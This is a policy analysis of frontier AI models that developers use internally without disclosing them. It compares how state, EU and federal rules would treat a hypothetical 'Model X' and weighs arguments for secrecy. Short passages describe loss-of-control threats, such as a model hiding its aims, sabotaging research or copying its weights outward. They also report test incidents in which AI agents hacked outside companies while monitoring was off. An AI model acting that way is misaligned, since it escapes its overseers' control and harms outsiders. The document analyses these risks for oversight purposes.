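# Secret AI models inside companies: when developers may withhold their existence, and how they could still be overseen

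## What an undisclosed AI model is and why it matters

An undisclosed AI model is a working model that its developer uses internally without having told the public that it exists. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google continually train new models and use them in-house well before selling them. As a result, the strongest model in the world at a given moment is usually one that only its developer's employees can use, and outsiders may or may not know about it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that the world cannot currently see what happens inside AI companies. Researchers, policymakers and the companies themselves disagree about whether a developer should ever have the right to keep a model's existence secret, and about who could check on a model the public has never heard of.

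The argument is about frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". An undisclosed model is an internally deployed model whose existence the developer has not made public.

*Under the Radar*, a policy paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the Trump administration, uses the term more narrowly, for models that only a company's staff know about. The definition used here also covers models that outsiders have examined in confidence, because the public still does not know about them. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, measures what AI systems can do and how risky they are. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that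 began in February 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR their most capable internal models.

An undisclosed model is also different from an unreleased one, though people often confuse the two. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later. In between, o3 was unreleased but publicly known. The same was true of the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level in a famous mathematics competition in 2025, which AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) cites as a case of hidden capability.

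### From the end of training to public release

Training sets a model's weights, the very long list of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. When the main training run ends, engineers can load the weights and get answers from the model, but it is not yet ready to be a product. Staff train it further so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. They also build the infrastructure that makes it cheap enough to serve to customers, and improve it on the tasks that matter most commercially. The America First Policy Institute estimates that this work takes weeks, but it can take longer. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023.

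Employees start using early versions before all this is finished, partly to find faults and partly because the model is useful. Anthropic's staff, for example, had worked with Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues.

Safety testing overlaps with internal use. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access to it for ten business days. METR also received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks (standardized tests for AI models) and written answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed an employee. METR (2026) made its observations on the next version, Claude Mythos 5.2, on September 23 and published a summary 47 days later, on November 9. It tested a snapshot of the model, which it elsewhere labels "Model 3 Early". Developers keep changing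 a model up to release, so any disclosure rule has to specify which version counts.

The last stage is release, which increasingly happens in two steps. A company first gives access to selected outsiders, such as security teams that defend important software, and later sells the model to everyone.

Companies also delay releases for reasons other than preparation. A model that speeds up research is worth more to its owner while competitors lack it. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, calling the model Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". Sottiaux added that the gain in productivity had brought some of the team's plans forward by six months. Companies can also hold a model back because they fear it is unsafe. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are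 too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that some staff at both companies think some of their unreleased models are too dangerous to release. If either motive grows stronger, some models will never be released.

### Five things a developer can keep secret

Secrecy about a model can refer to at least five separate things. A developer may hide that the model exists. It may acknowledge the model but hide what it can do, such as how well it finds flaws in software. It may hide what staff use the model for, such as answering email or designing the next model. It may hide how it safeguards the model, including who has access, what monitoring runs, and how well the servers resist intruders. It may also keep the model's weights to itself. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own hardware with the safeguards removed.

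A company can open one of these layers without opening the others. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that mentioned two internal models. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, one of them was "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and for internal use only. The public therefore learned that the model existed and roughly how capable it was, but could not use it.

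The present dispute is mainly about whether companies should disclose that a model exists. Hardly anyone involved wants them to publish the weights of their strongest models, and most accept that some details of capabilities and safeguards would help attackers. Disclosing a model's existence seems to do the least harm. It is also useful, even though everybody already assumes that the big companies have something better in-house, because a general assumption is hard to act on. Outsiders need to know that a particular model has been running since a particular date before they can ask about the other four layers. A journalist, a legislator or an employee of a rival could then ask what the model does and who has tested it.

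### How far ahead the internal models are

The internal-public gap is the difference between a company's best internal model and the best model the public can use. It can be expressed in time or in capability, and published estimates do not all measure the same thing.

The America First Policy Institute estimates that undisclosed models are about two months ahead of the most capable public models as of early 2026. It does not show how it reached this figure, so the estimate is best read as an informed guess.

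*If it's not safe for the public*, which Brinton posted in November 2026, gives a better-documented estimate. It uses a METR chart of Anthropic's public and internal models, which places each internal version at the date when most employees could use it. For each day from late February to late September 2026, Brinton compared the score of the best internal model with that of the best publicly available one. The average gap was about 5 points, or 5.4 after allowing for the weeks when Anthropic had withdrawn its public model Fable.

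The points are from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a public index in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Its statistical method estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty at the same time, so it can rank models that never took the same tests. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, a score of 142.7, and o3, from April 2025, a score of 147.1, so five points is slightly more than the difference between them. Epoch AI acknowledges that the index overrates some models because developers can tune them to do well on particular benchmarks.

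Brinton's points, however, are on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index. As *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains, the AECI uses the same method but adds Anthropic's internal benchmarks. Outsiders cannot rerun those benchmarks, and the scores do not match the public ones. The day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which describes the model and its tests, Anthropic issued a correction renaming its version of the index to distinguish it from the public one.

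This makes it risky to convert 5 points into months, but a rough estimate is still informative. The top score on the public index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If a point meant the same on both scales, which nobody has shown, 5 points would be a little over four months of progress at that rate, or about two months at double the rate.

The figure of double reflects METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, which Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of Brinton's chart, is based on about 11 weeks of internal company data and on interviews with employees. If that conclusion is right, measuring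 the gap in months alone is misleading, because a company that always releases two months late will have twice as large a lead in capability once its pace doubles, even if its release policy stays the same.

METR's assessment is the closest look any outsider has published, but it leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed this evidence on the ground that it could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list what was missing. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

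The 5 points call for caution for two more reasons. They describe only one company, and they measure its lead over what the public can *use*, so a model that Anthropic had announced but not released would widen the gap without being a secret. Anthropic's best model must therefore have been undisclosed on fewer days than it was ahead. Other companies release nothing. The America First Policy Institute says the US government has no view into Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, for that reason. No estimate of the gap covers that company.

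### What can go wrong before release

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that testing before sale is not enough for powerful AI, because a company can endanger outsiders merely by possessing a model or using it internally. Such testing is enough for most products. Crash tests, for example, can wait until a car is nearly ready, because a car doesn't injure drivers before it leaves the factory. METR considered laboratories that study dangerous pathogens a better comparison, since they must take strong precautions long before they have anything to sell.

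Theft is the most obvious danger. A company can end most risks of using a model by switching it off, but the weights remain on its servers, where they can still be stolen. Internal models are also more valuable to steal than public ones, since a foreign government that steals one doesn't have to wait months for the public version. The America First Policy Institute adds that the thief might then have stronger cyberattack tools than the people defending American infrastructure, who have never had access to the model.

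Insiders could also cause harm. Employees typically have unrestricted access to the newest model, and one of them could use it for private or political ends. METR doubts that society wants a few people to decide in secret how to use such systems.

Another risk is loss of control, in which the model pursues aims that nobody gave it. An AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks on its own) could sabotage research or copy its weights to outside computers. Stix and colleagues worry most about a model that hides its aims while it does the company's AI research, because it would be helping to build its own successor. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 essay from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that the model that automates research inside the company shapes the goals of whatever the company later releases, so a safety check at release may come too late.

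The last danger exists even if the models work as intended. A company whose models greatly speed up its own research could get far ahead of its rivals and the government, and gain economic and political power without anyone outside noticing.

Secrecy adds less to these risks in some cases than one might think. Announcing a model does nothing to secure its weights, and METR acknowledges in a footnote that hiding a model's existence gives some protection against theft. METR objects to secrecy because the public bears a risk it has not heard of and cannot prepare for. Its example is an image generator without safeguards, which can easily fool people who don't know it exists and so don't know to distrust photographs. METR proposed earlier testing, stronger internal monitoring, protection for whistleblowers and published policies on how a company handles dangerous capabilities, but it did not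 ask companies to announce every model at once. It compared responsible disclosure to the handling of software flaws, which researchers often report privately before they publish them.

METR's examples were mostly hypothetical when it wrote this, but by the fall of 2026 there were real ones. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a September 29 briefing in which Alan Chan and Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI warned that companies often run internal models with fewer safeguards than the public versions. Two incidents support their warning. OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during a test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI's monitoring missed the agents' activity. When Claude models hacked three companies, they too lacked the monitoring that public versions have, according to Anthropic. Both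 incidents happened during tests, so they are weaker evidence about everyday internal use, and Chan called the missing safeguards only "potentially a factor" in recent incidents. The incidents still show that a model can harm outsiders before any customer has used it.

### Model X

An invented case makes it easier to compare the proposals. Suppose that a large American developer trains a frontier model, here called Model X, on the following schedule:

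- January 18, 2027: the main training run ends.
- February 1 (day 1): the company opens Model X to its research and engineering staff.
- February 15 (day 15): internal tests show that Model X finds software flaws better than any public model.
- April 11 (day 70): staff begin training a successor, with Model X writing much of the code.
- May 11 (day 100): staff still use Model X every day, and the company has announced nothing.

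There are four main views on what the company owes, and to whom. Some people think it may stay silent for as long as it likes, because an announcement helps rivals and thieves. Others think it must tell the public, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who argues against building such systems in secret. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) also argues for public disclosure, and would require 90 days of public release before a model may help build its successor. The America First Policy Institute would have the company inform the government, and probably give it access, without requiring a public announcement. The fourth proposal is to let independent auditors examine Model X inside the company and judge its risks while keeping its existence confidential.

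## What the law now requires developers to reveal

During Model X's 100 days, no American statute on AI would require its developer to tell the public that it exists. California and New York would each receive confidential summaries that might mention Model X. European law may require more disclosure, depending on how regulators interpret a few phrases. The U.S. federal government would have to rely on the company to share information voluntarily.

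The answers depend on the company. Suppose it used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train Model X, had revenue of over $500 million last year, and has staff in California, New York, Illinois and Ireland.

### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on September 29, 2025. It covers any developer that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations, so the law applies to a company before its model works. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Safe Superintelligence has no released model to sell, so it presumably earns too little to qualify. If so, it does not have to send California summaries about the internal use of its models.

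SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report no later than when it deploys a new frontier model. The law defines deploying as giving a third party access to a model to use, change or copy it, or combine it with other software. Nobody outside the company has Model X, so no report is due during the 100 days. Lending the model to METR for testing wouldn't change this, because the definition excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Giving it to outside security teams to defend their own software would probably make a report due, since those teams would be using it.

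Even then, the public might not find out how long the company had been using Model X. The report has to include the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and, for a large developer, summaries of its risk assessments, but it doesn't have to include the date internal use began.

Before release, a large developer's main duty is to send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models. An incident counts as catastrophic if it alone causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and is of a kind listed in the law, such as a model evading its developer's control or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Even if the company sent its last summary on January 31, the day before staff got Model X, the next would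 be due around April 30 (day 89), so a developer on the three-month schedule files at least once in the 100 days.

The filing might not mention Model X, however. The duty covers "any assessment", so a company that hasn't yet assessed the model's internal use has nothing to summarize. SB 53 doesn't require the filing to include the model's name, its test scores or the date staff started using it. The company can also replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable schedule" just by informing the office in writing. If six months counts as reasonable, Model X could pass day 100 without any filing.

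*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares four sets of American and European rules as of January 2026 and emphasizes a different problem with SB 53. The law requires each large developer to publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, including how it reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". But SB 53 defines neither "internal use" nor "extensively". Kwon and Casper point out that the threshold could depend on how long staff use the model, how much they use it, or how far the company relies on its output.

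The company could say that its use of Model X in February was an extended test. That would be hard to maintain by day 70, when the model is writing much of its successor's code. But the vague word matters less than Kwon and Casper suggest, because it appears only in the passage about reviews, and the duty to send summaries applies to internal use of any extent. The larger gap is that the company decides which assessments to make and what to put in the summaries.

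Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign government copied Model X on day 30, the company would not have to report it under this law until serious harm followed. Deception by the model can count even if no one is injured, but only if the model uses it to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring, it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and it shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

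The summaries stay secret once they reach the state. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. SB 53 expressly lets officials share incident reports and certain employees' reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but it doesn't list the internal-use summaries, so federal officials can't rely on California to tell them about Model X.

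SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If a journalist asked on day 50 whether the company had a stronger model, the company could decline to answer. Falsely answering "no" might not violate the ban either, because the answer would be about the model's existence and not directly about its risk.

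The penalties are modest. Only the state attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal agency. An agency that wanted Model X kept secret could therefore try to make secrecy a term of its contract.

### New York and Illinois

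The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, a month before staff get Model X. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed a negotiated amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the original with a text that closely follows SB 53. Like SB 53, the new text requires developers to publish a framework, and it defines "deploy" the same way and leaves "extensively" undefined.

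Some of the differences favor the regulator. A special office in the Department of Financial Services receives the summaries of risk from internal use, and developers need its agreement to submit them on a schedule other than every three months. The office may forward summaries to other government bodies, which SB 53 doesn't expressly allow. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

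New York also makes large developers register. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration had opened and that Attorney General Letitia James had set up a unit to enforce the law. A registration statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the office publishes a list of registered companies. The statement doesn't have to list models, so Model X's developer could register without revealing that Model X exists.

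The act applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York State. A company that kept Model X away from its New York staff could argue that the act did not cover that model. The clause that shields internal-use reports from public records requests mistakenly refers to section 1421, but the duty to send those reports is in section 1422. A court would probably read the clause as the legislature intended, and a separate clause protects reports that the office forwards.

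The office can write rules to implement the act, and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. This authority may let it ask developers about each new internal model without a new statute.

Illinois later passed a law that requires more checking. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on July 7, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency management agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). They must also report incidents within 72 hours.

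From January 1, 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor must get all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The auditor judges whether the company complied with the law, so it might come across an undisclosed model, but the requirement takes effect more than seven months too late for Model X.

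### The European Union

The EU's AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system. The model is the trained core, and the system is what people use after a company adds an interface, tools and permissions. This distinction determines whether the Act applies to Model X.

A company can bring a *system* under the Act by either placing it on the market or putting it into service. Under Article 3(11), putting into service includes supplying a system for the company's "own use". Staff in Ireland who open Model X in a coding tool on February 1 are arguably using a system that the company has put into service. For general-purpose *models*, however, Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing on the market, and the company hasn't offered Model X to anyone.

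Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, partly closes this gap. Under this recital, a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into the provider's own system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper, relying on a 2025 analysis by Matteo Pistillo, conclude that this would bring most internal models in operational use under the Act, because companies nearly always connect them to tools and infrastructure.

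That conclusion is probably too confident. Under the same recital, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to providing a product or service to third parties and don't affect people's rights. The developer of Model X would say that it could sell its existing products without Model X. A regulator could answer that from day 70 Model X is building the company's next product. Recitals guide interpretation but don't bind as articles do, and Kwon and Casper themselves call the key boundaries untested.

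The research exemptions are a weaker defense. Article 2(6) excludes systems that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper interpret this as covering systems such as models built for safety experiments, but not the use of AI to speed up commercial development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. The company could argue that everything up to day 100 was development, but that is hard to reconcile with its engineers relying on the model every day.

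If the Act does cover Model X, Article 52 could require the company to notify the European Commission before training ends on January 18. The provider of a model with systemic risk must give notice within two weeks of the model meeting the conditions, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and a company that plans its computing budget in advance could know before training ends that its model will exceed that number. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. This publication requirement is the AI rule now in force most likely to reveal Model X to the public before release.

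The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties under the Act. Companies that sign it agree to assess risks over a model's whole life and to report serious incidents even if they never release the model. They must also write a detailed Model Report, with test results and descriptions of capabilities, when they place a model on the market. Kwon and Casper say that for purely internal models regulators will mostly see only the company's general safety framework. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97, because if putting Model X to work counts as placing it on the market, the company owes a Model Report too.

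### The federal government

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, is the main federal measure. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified process that measures their skill at cyberattack and defense.

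Developers that take part can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The developer of Model X hasn't planned a release, so this period never begins.

Another clause could reach further by letting developers ask the government to determine whether models "under development" qualify as covered. On day 15, when tests show that Model X finds software flaws better than any public model, the company could bring those results to the NSA, but it wouldn't have to. The America First Policy Institute finds it unclear whether this clause would give officials access to a model during development, and at what stage. The framework might answer this, but the government hasn't published it, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

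The order says its section on frontier models doesn't authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. That disclaimer doesn't mention mandatory reporting, which some proposals would add, but the order doesn't require any.

On June 12, ten days after the order, the administration used an older law to restrict access to two of Anthropic's models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs a license for a particular export. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude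 Mythos 5*, an article in Cyber Security News. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone.

This federal order restricted who could use a model inside the company that built it, but it did nothing about undisclosed models. The America First Policy Institute cites a reportedly leaked copy of the letter that names Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 but not their successors or equivalents. Some reports suggested that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June, and under that wording Anthropic's foreign staff could have used it freely. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) appeared, so the evidence for the exact wording is indirect. However, the later letter that eased the controls refers to "the Claude Mythos 5 Model", which is consistent with the order covering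 only the named models.

That later letter let approved organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. It also recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases for the models in question, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on June 30. It could send a similar letter about Model X, but only after learning that Model X exists.

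The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six companies signed on September 29, 2026, comes closer to Model X's situation. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, committed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training as well as deployment. An internal team is to check the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator is to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee is to oversee the whole process.

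If Model X's developer had signed the two-page accord, an outsider could well learn about the model before the public did. But the accord creates no regulatory requirement, though Trump called it morally binding. None of the controls Mascellino describes involves telling the government or the public about a new model.

At least one bill in Congress would, as written, cover internal models. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require anyone developing advanced AI for use in interstate or foreign commerce to give the Department of Energy code, training data and model weights on request. Its main sanction, a ban on deploying models that don't comply, applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper argue that the department would also have to know whom to ask. A company could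 run a powerful model internally for years without receiving a request, unless an employee spoke up.

Federal law could also remove the requirements that states have added. In June 2026 a bipartisan group circulated a draft that would create a federal AI framework and temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Under its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. If the final text overrode state frontier-safety laws and had no equivalent reporting duty, the developer would no longer have to submit confidential summaries about Model X.

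### Rules for a model that keeps changing

Kwon and Casper, like METR, think that rules borrowed from product safety fit AI badly. They add that an internal model may never reach a finished version to test. A released model has to stay fairly stable because customers build on it. Nobody outside the company depends on an internal model, so staff can retrain it weekly, connect it to new tools and split it into several versions for different jobs.

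All these rules leave the company much discretion over which changes matter. California and New York let each developer explain in its framework when a modification is substantial enough to require a new disclosure. The EU's Code is stricter because it lists events, such as access to new tools, as reasons to update a Model Report, but the developer still judges whether a change undermines its earlier safety case. The company might assess Model X on February 1, then make dozens of small changes by the end of March and treat each as too minor to matter. A summary sent on April 1 could then describe a model that staff no longer use.

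Kwon and Casper discuss two ways to define the trigger better. It could depend on what a model does, such as whether the company relies on it for important work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. This would cover Model X by day 70 at the latest, but regulators would depend on the company to describe the work honestly. The trigger could instead be a threshold for the total computing power spent on running a model. That is easier to verify and harder to game, but a model that answers millions of harmless emails could cross the threshold before one that designs its successor.

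The paper's comparison still holds for California, but other parts need correcting. It predates the executive order, the export controls and the accord. Its section numbers match the amended text of RAISE, which became law in New York only after January 2026. The paper also found no independent way to verify what developers tell American states. That is still true of California and New York, but Illinois will have its auditors from 2028.

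### What a listed company must tell investors

Securities law has no special rule for AI models, and it doesn't require a listed company to reveal everything investors would like to know. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), part of the main antifraud rule, although a half-truth can. The company's regular reports must still cover certain subjects if they are material, such as its efforts to develop new products and known trends that could affect its results. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Under the long-standing deadlines, a large company with a calendar fiscal year would file its annual report by March 1 (day 29) and its first-quarter report by May 10 (day 99). The developer of Model X could probably satisfy these rules with general language about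 investing in new models. Its position would be weaker if it told investors on day 99 that AI *might* one day speed up its research, when Model X had been writing its successor's code for a month. Section 13(b)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act contains a national security exemption, but it lifts only the duties in section 13(b)(2) to keep accurate books and adequate accounting controls, so it doesn't excuse misleading investors. It also protects only people who act on a specific written directive from the head of a federal agency, under presidential authority, so a company can't invoke it by itself. A directive expires after a year unless the agency head renews it in writing.

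### Model X under each regime

The table assumes that the company keeps to its schedule and gives Model X to no outside user before day 100.

| Regime | Who must learn of Model X | What the company must provide | By which day | Does the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Perhaps the Office of Emergency Services | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, which need not name the model | Day 89 at the latest on the three-month schedule; later if the company sets another reasonable schedule | No |
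| New York, RAISE Act | Perhaps an office in the Department of Financial Services | The same kind of summary | About day 60, unless the office agrees to another schedule | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Perhaps the state emergency management agency | Regular summaries of internal-use risk assessments; an annual audit from 2028 | On a regular schedule; the audit comes too late | Probably not |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The European Commission, if internal use counts as placing the model on the market | Notice of a model with systemic risk; for signatories of the Code, also a Model Report | Notice possibly before day 1; the Model Report when internal use begins | Possibly, through the Commission's list |
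| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody | Nothing; the company may offer access or ask the NSA for a determination | None | No |
| Export controls of June 2026 | Nobody | Nothing; the order named two other models, and Commerce has withdrawn it | None | No |
| White House Accord (signatories only) | An outside auditor and a board committee, as a voluntary commitment | Evidence that internal controls work | No legal deadline | No |
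| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | The Department of Energy, if it asks | Code, training data and weights | When the department asks | No |
| Securities law (listed companies only) | Investors, if silence about Model X would make a report misleading or leave out a required material fact | Accurate reports, though not necessarily the model's name | Day 29 (annual report) and day 99 (quarterly report) | Only if the company can't comply in general terms |

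## The case for letting developers stay silent

The developer of Model X can legally keep the model secret from the American public for all 100 days. People who think it should keep that freedom usually argue about what an announcement reveals, and to whom, rather than claiming that a company may hide a model forever. These arguments come from the companies, from policy writers who worry about theft, and from Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), a philosopher's analysis that predates today's models.

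### What an announcement could give away

Suppose the company announces on day 15 that Model X finds software flaws better than any public model. Foreign intelligence services then know which company has a model worth stealing. AI Frontiers points out that a leading training run costs close to $1 billion and needs chips that American export controls try to keep from adversaries, so stealing a finished model may be more attractive than building one. The research institute RAND rates AI companies' security from SL1, enough to stop hobbyists, to SL5, enough to stop the world's best attackers. In 2025 Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with SL2. A company that can't yet keep out the best attackers has some reason not to reveal that it has such a model.

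Disclosure would also help rivals. Their research managers have to divide scarce computing power among ideas that may not work, and knowing that another company has already reached a result helps them choose. It also makes it easier to raise money to pursue the same result.

Developers also have ordinary commercial reasons to stay silent. Customers might put off buying the company's current model if they knew a better one was coming, and competitors could time their launches to match. Bostrom adds that firms invest in new ideas partly because they can profit before others copy them, so a rule that shortens this head start could reduce research.

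An early announcement could also cause alarm before anyone can do much about the danger. If Model X can find flaws in hospital software, hospitals need patches, which take time to write and install. AI Frontiers calls the period between a capability's appearance inside a company and its public release an "adaptation buffer", during which security firms could use the model to fix flaws before attackers have anything similar.

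Companies seldom explain their silence. In March 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the company was "being deliberate about how we release" its new model because of the model's capabilities (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*). That is a reason to release a model slowly, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic had kept quiet about the model. Anthropic also gave this reason only after Fortune had found out about the model.

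### Bostrom on racing

Bostrom worries mainly that openness shortens the leading developer's head start. A developer might have a working system but need six more months to design, build and test the controls that would make it safe. It can take that time if its head start is long, but if several rivals are close behind, pausing could hand the lead to somebody less careful. A short head start also rules out safety measures that reduce performance, such as a safe design that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

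This argument mainly concerns the open publication of source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. Bostrom treats openness about *capabilities* separately and finds its effects mixed. It would help society plan and would show governments when to step in. But he also cites a simple mathematical model he developed with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman. In it, the race gets more dangerous on average when teams learn more about each other's capabilities, even though nothing they learn helps them design AI. The teams can trade safety for speed, and a team that learns it has a close rival has reason to give up more safety.

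That result is the best theoretical support for keeping a model secret, but it is weak. Rivals would learn much less about Model X's capabilities from a bare announcement that it exists than the teams learn in the theoretical model. The result also depends on rivals being able to speed up, but Kokotajlo, who once feared that announcements would accelerate the race, now expects rivals to go about as fast as they can either way.

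In his 2017 paper on openness in AI, Bostrom tentatively judges that giving many people more foresight would be good for politics on balance. Defenders of secrecy can answer that he also thinks openness has the fewest drawbacks while advanced AI is still far off, because rivals would learn the same things anyway before the final stage of development. If that stage is now close, as many forecasters believe, a company's lead matters more than it did in 2017.

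### Knowing that a model exists and knowing how it works

Some of these harms can happen only if outsiders know how a model works or have access to it. Trade secrets are the clearest case, because a competitor can't copy a training method just from knowing that Model X exists. Bostrom's argument about code and algorithms is also about method. Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers, requires access to those answers. These three arguments support keeping methods secret and restricting access, but they don't justify hiding the model's existence.

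Two accidental leaks at Anthropic in March 2026 illustrate the difference. The first revealed that Mythos existed and included a description of it and some claims about its abilities. Days later, Anthropic exposed the source code of its coding tool Claude Code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). Competitors could study that code line by line, but the Mythos description would not have helped them much to build a similar model.

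The risk of theft partly supports silence. Announcing a model doesn't give thieves a way in, but it can move a company up their list of targets. This matters little for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which must already be near the top. It could matter more for a small company that has attracted no attention.

The arguments about rivals and alarm apply mostly to revealing what a model can do. If the company said only that staff had been using a new model since February 1, rivals would learn almost nothing, because they already assume this. These arguments would justify hiding the test results from day 15, but not the model's existence.

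Defenders of silence can reasonably reply that it is hard to disclose a model's existence without also revealing what it can do. Once people know about Model X, they will ask about its capabilities. If a company that normally boasts about its test scores suddenly declines to discuss hacking, its refusal suggests that the model is good at it. Courts face a similar problem when an agency refuses to confirm that certain records exist. In my view, this is the strongest argument for hiding a model's existence, but it applies only to models with an unusual and dangerous skill, so it doesn't justify routinely hiding every internal model.

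### When the government wants the secret

The case looks different if the state imposes the secrecy. Suppose American intelligence agencies used Model X to find flaws in another country's networks. If that country learned of the model, it could hurry to fix its software and make the model less useful, so the agencies would have a reason to hide the model's existence as well as its design. The obvious precedent is the Manhattan Project, the secret program that built the first atomic bombs.

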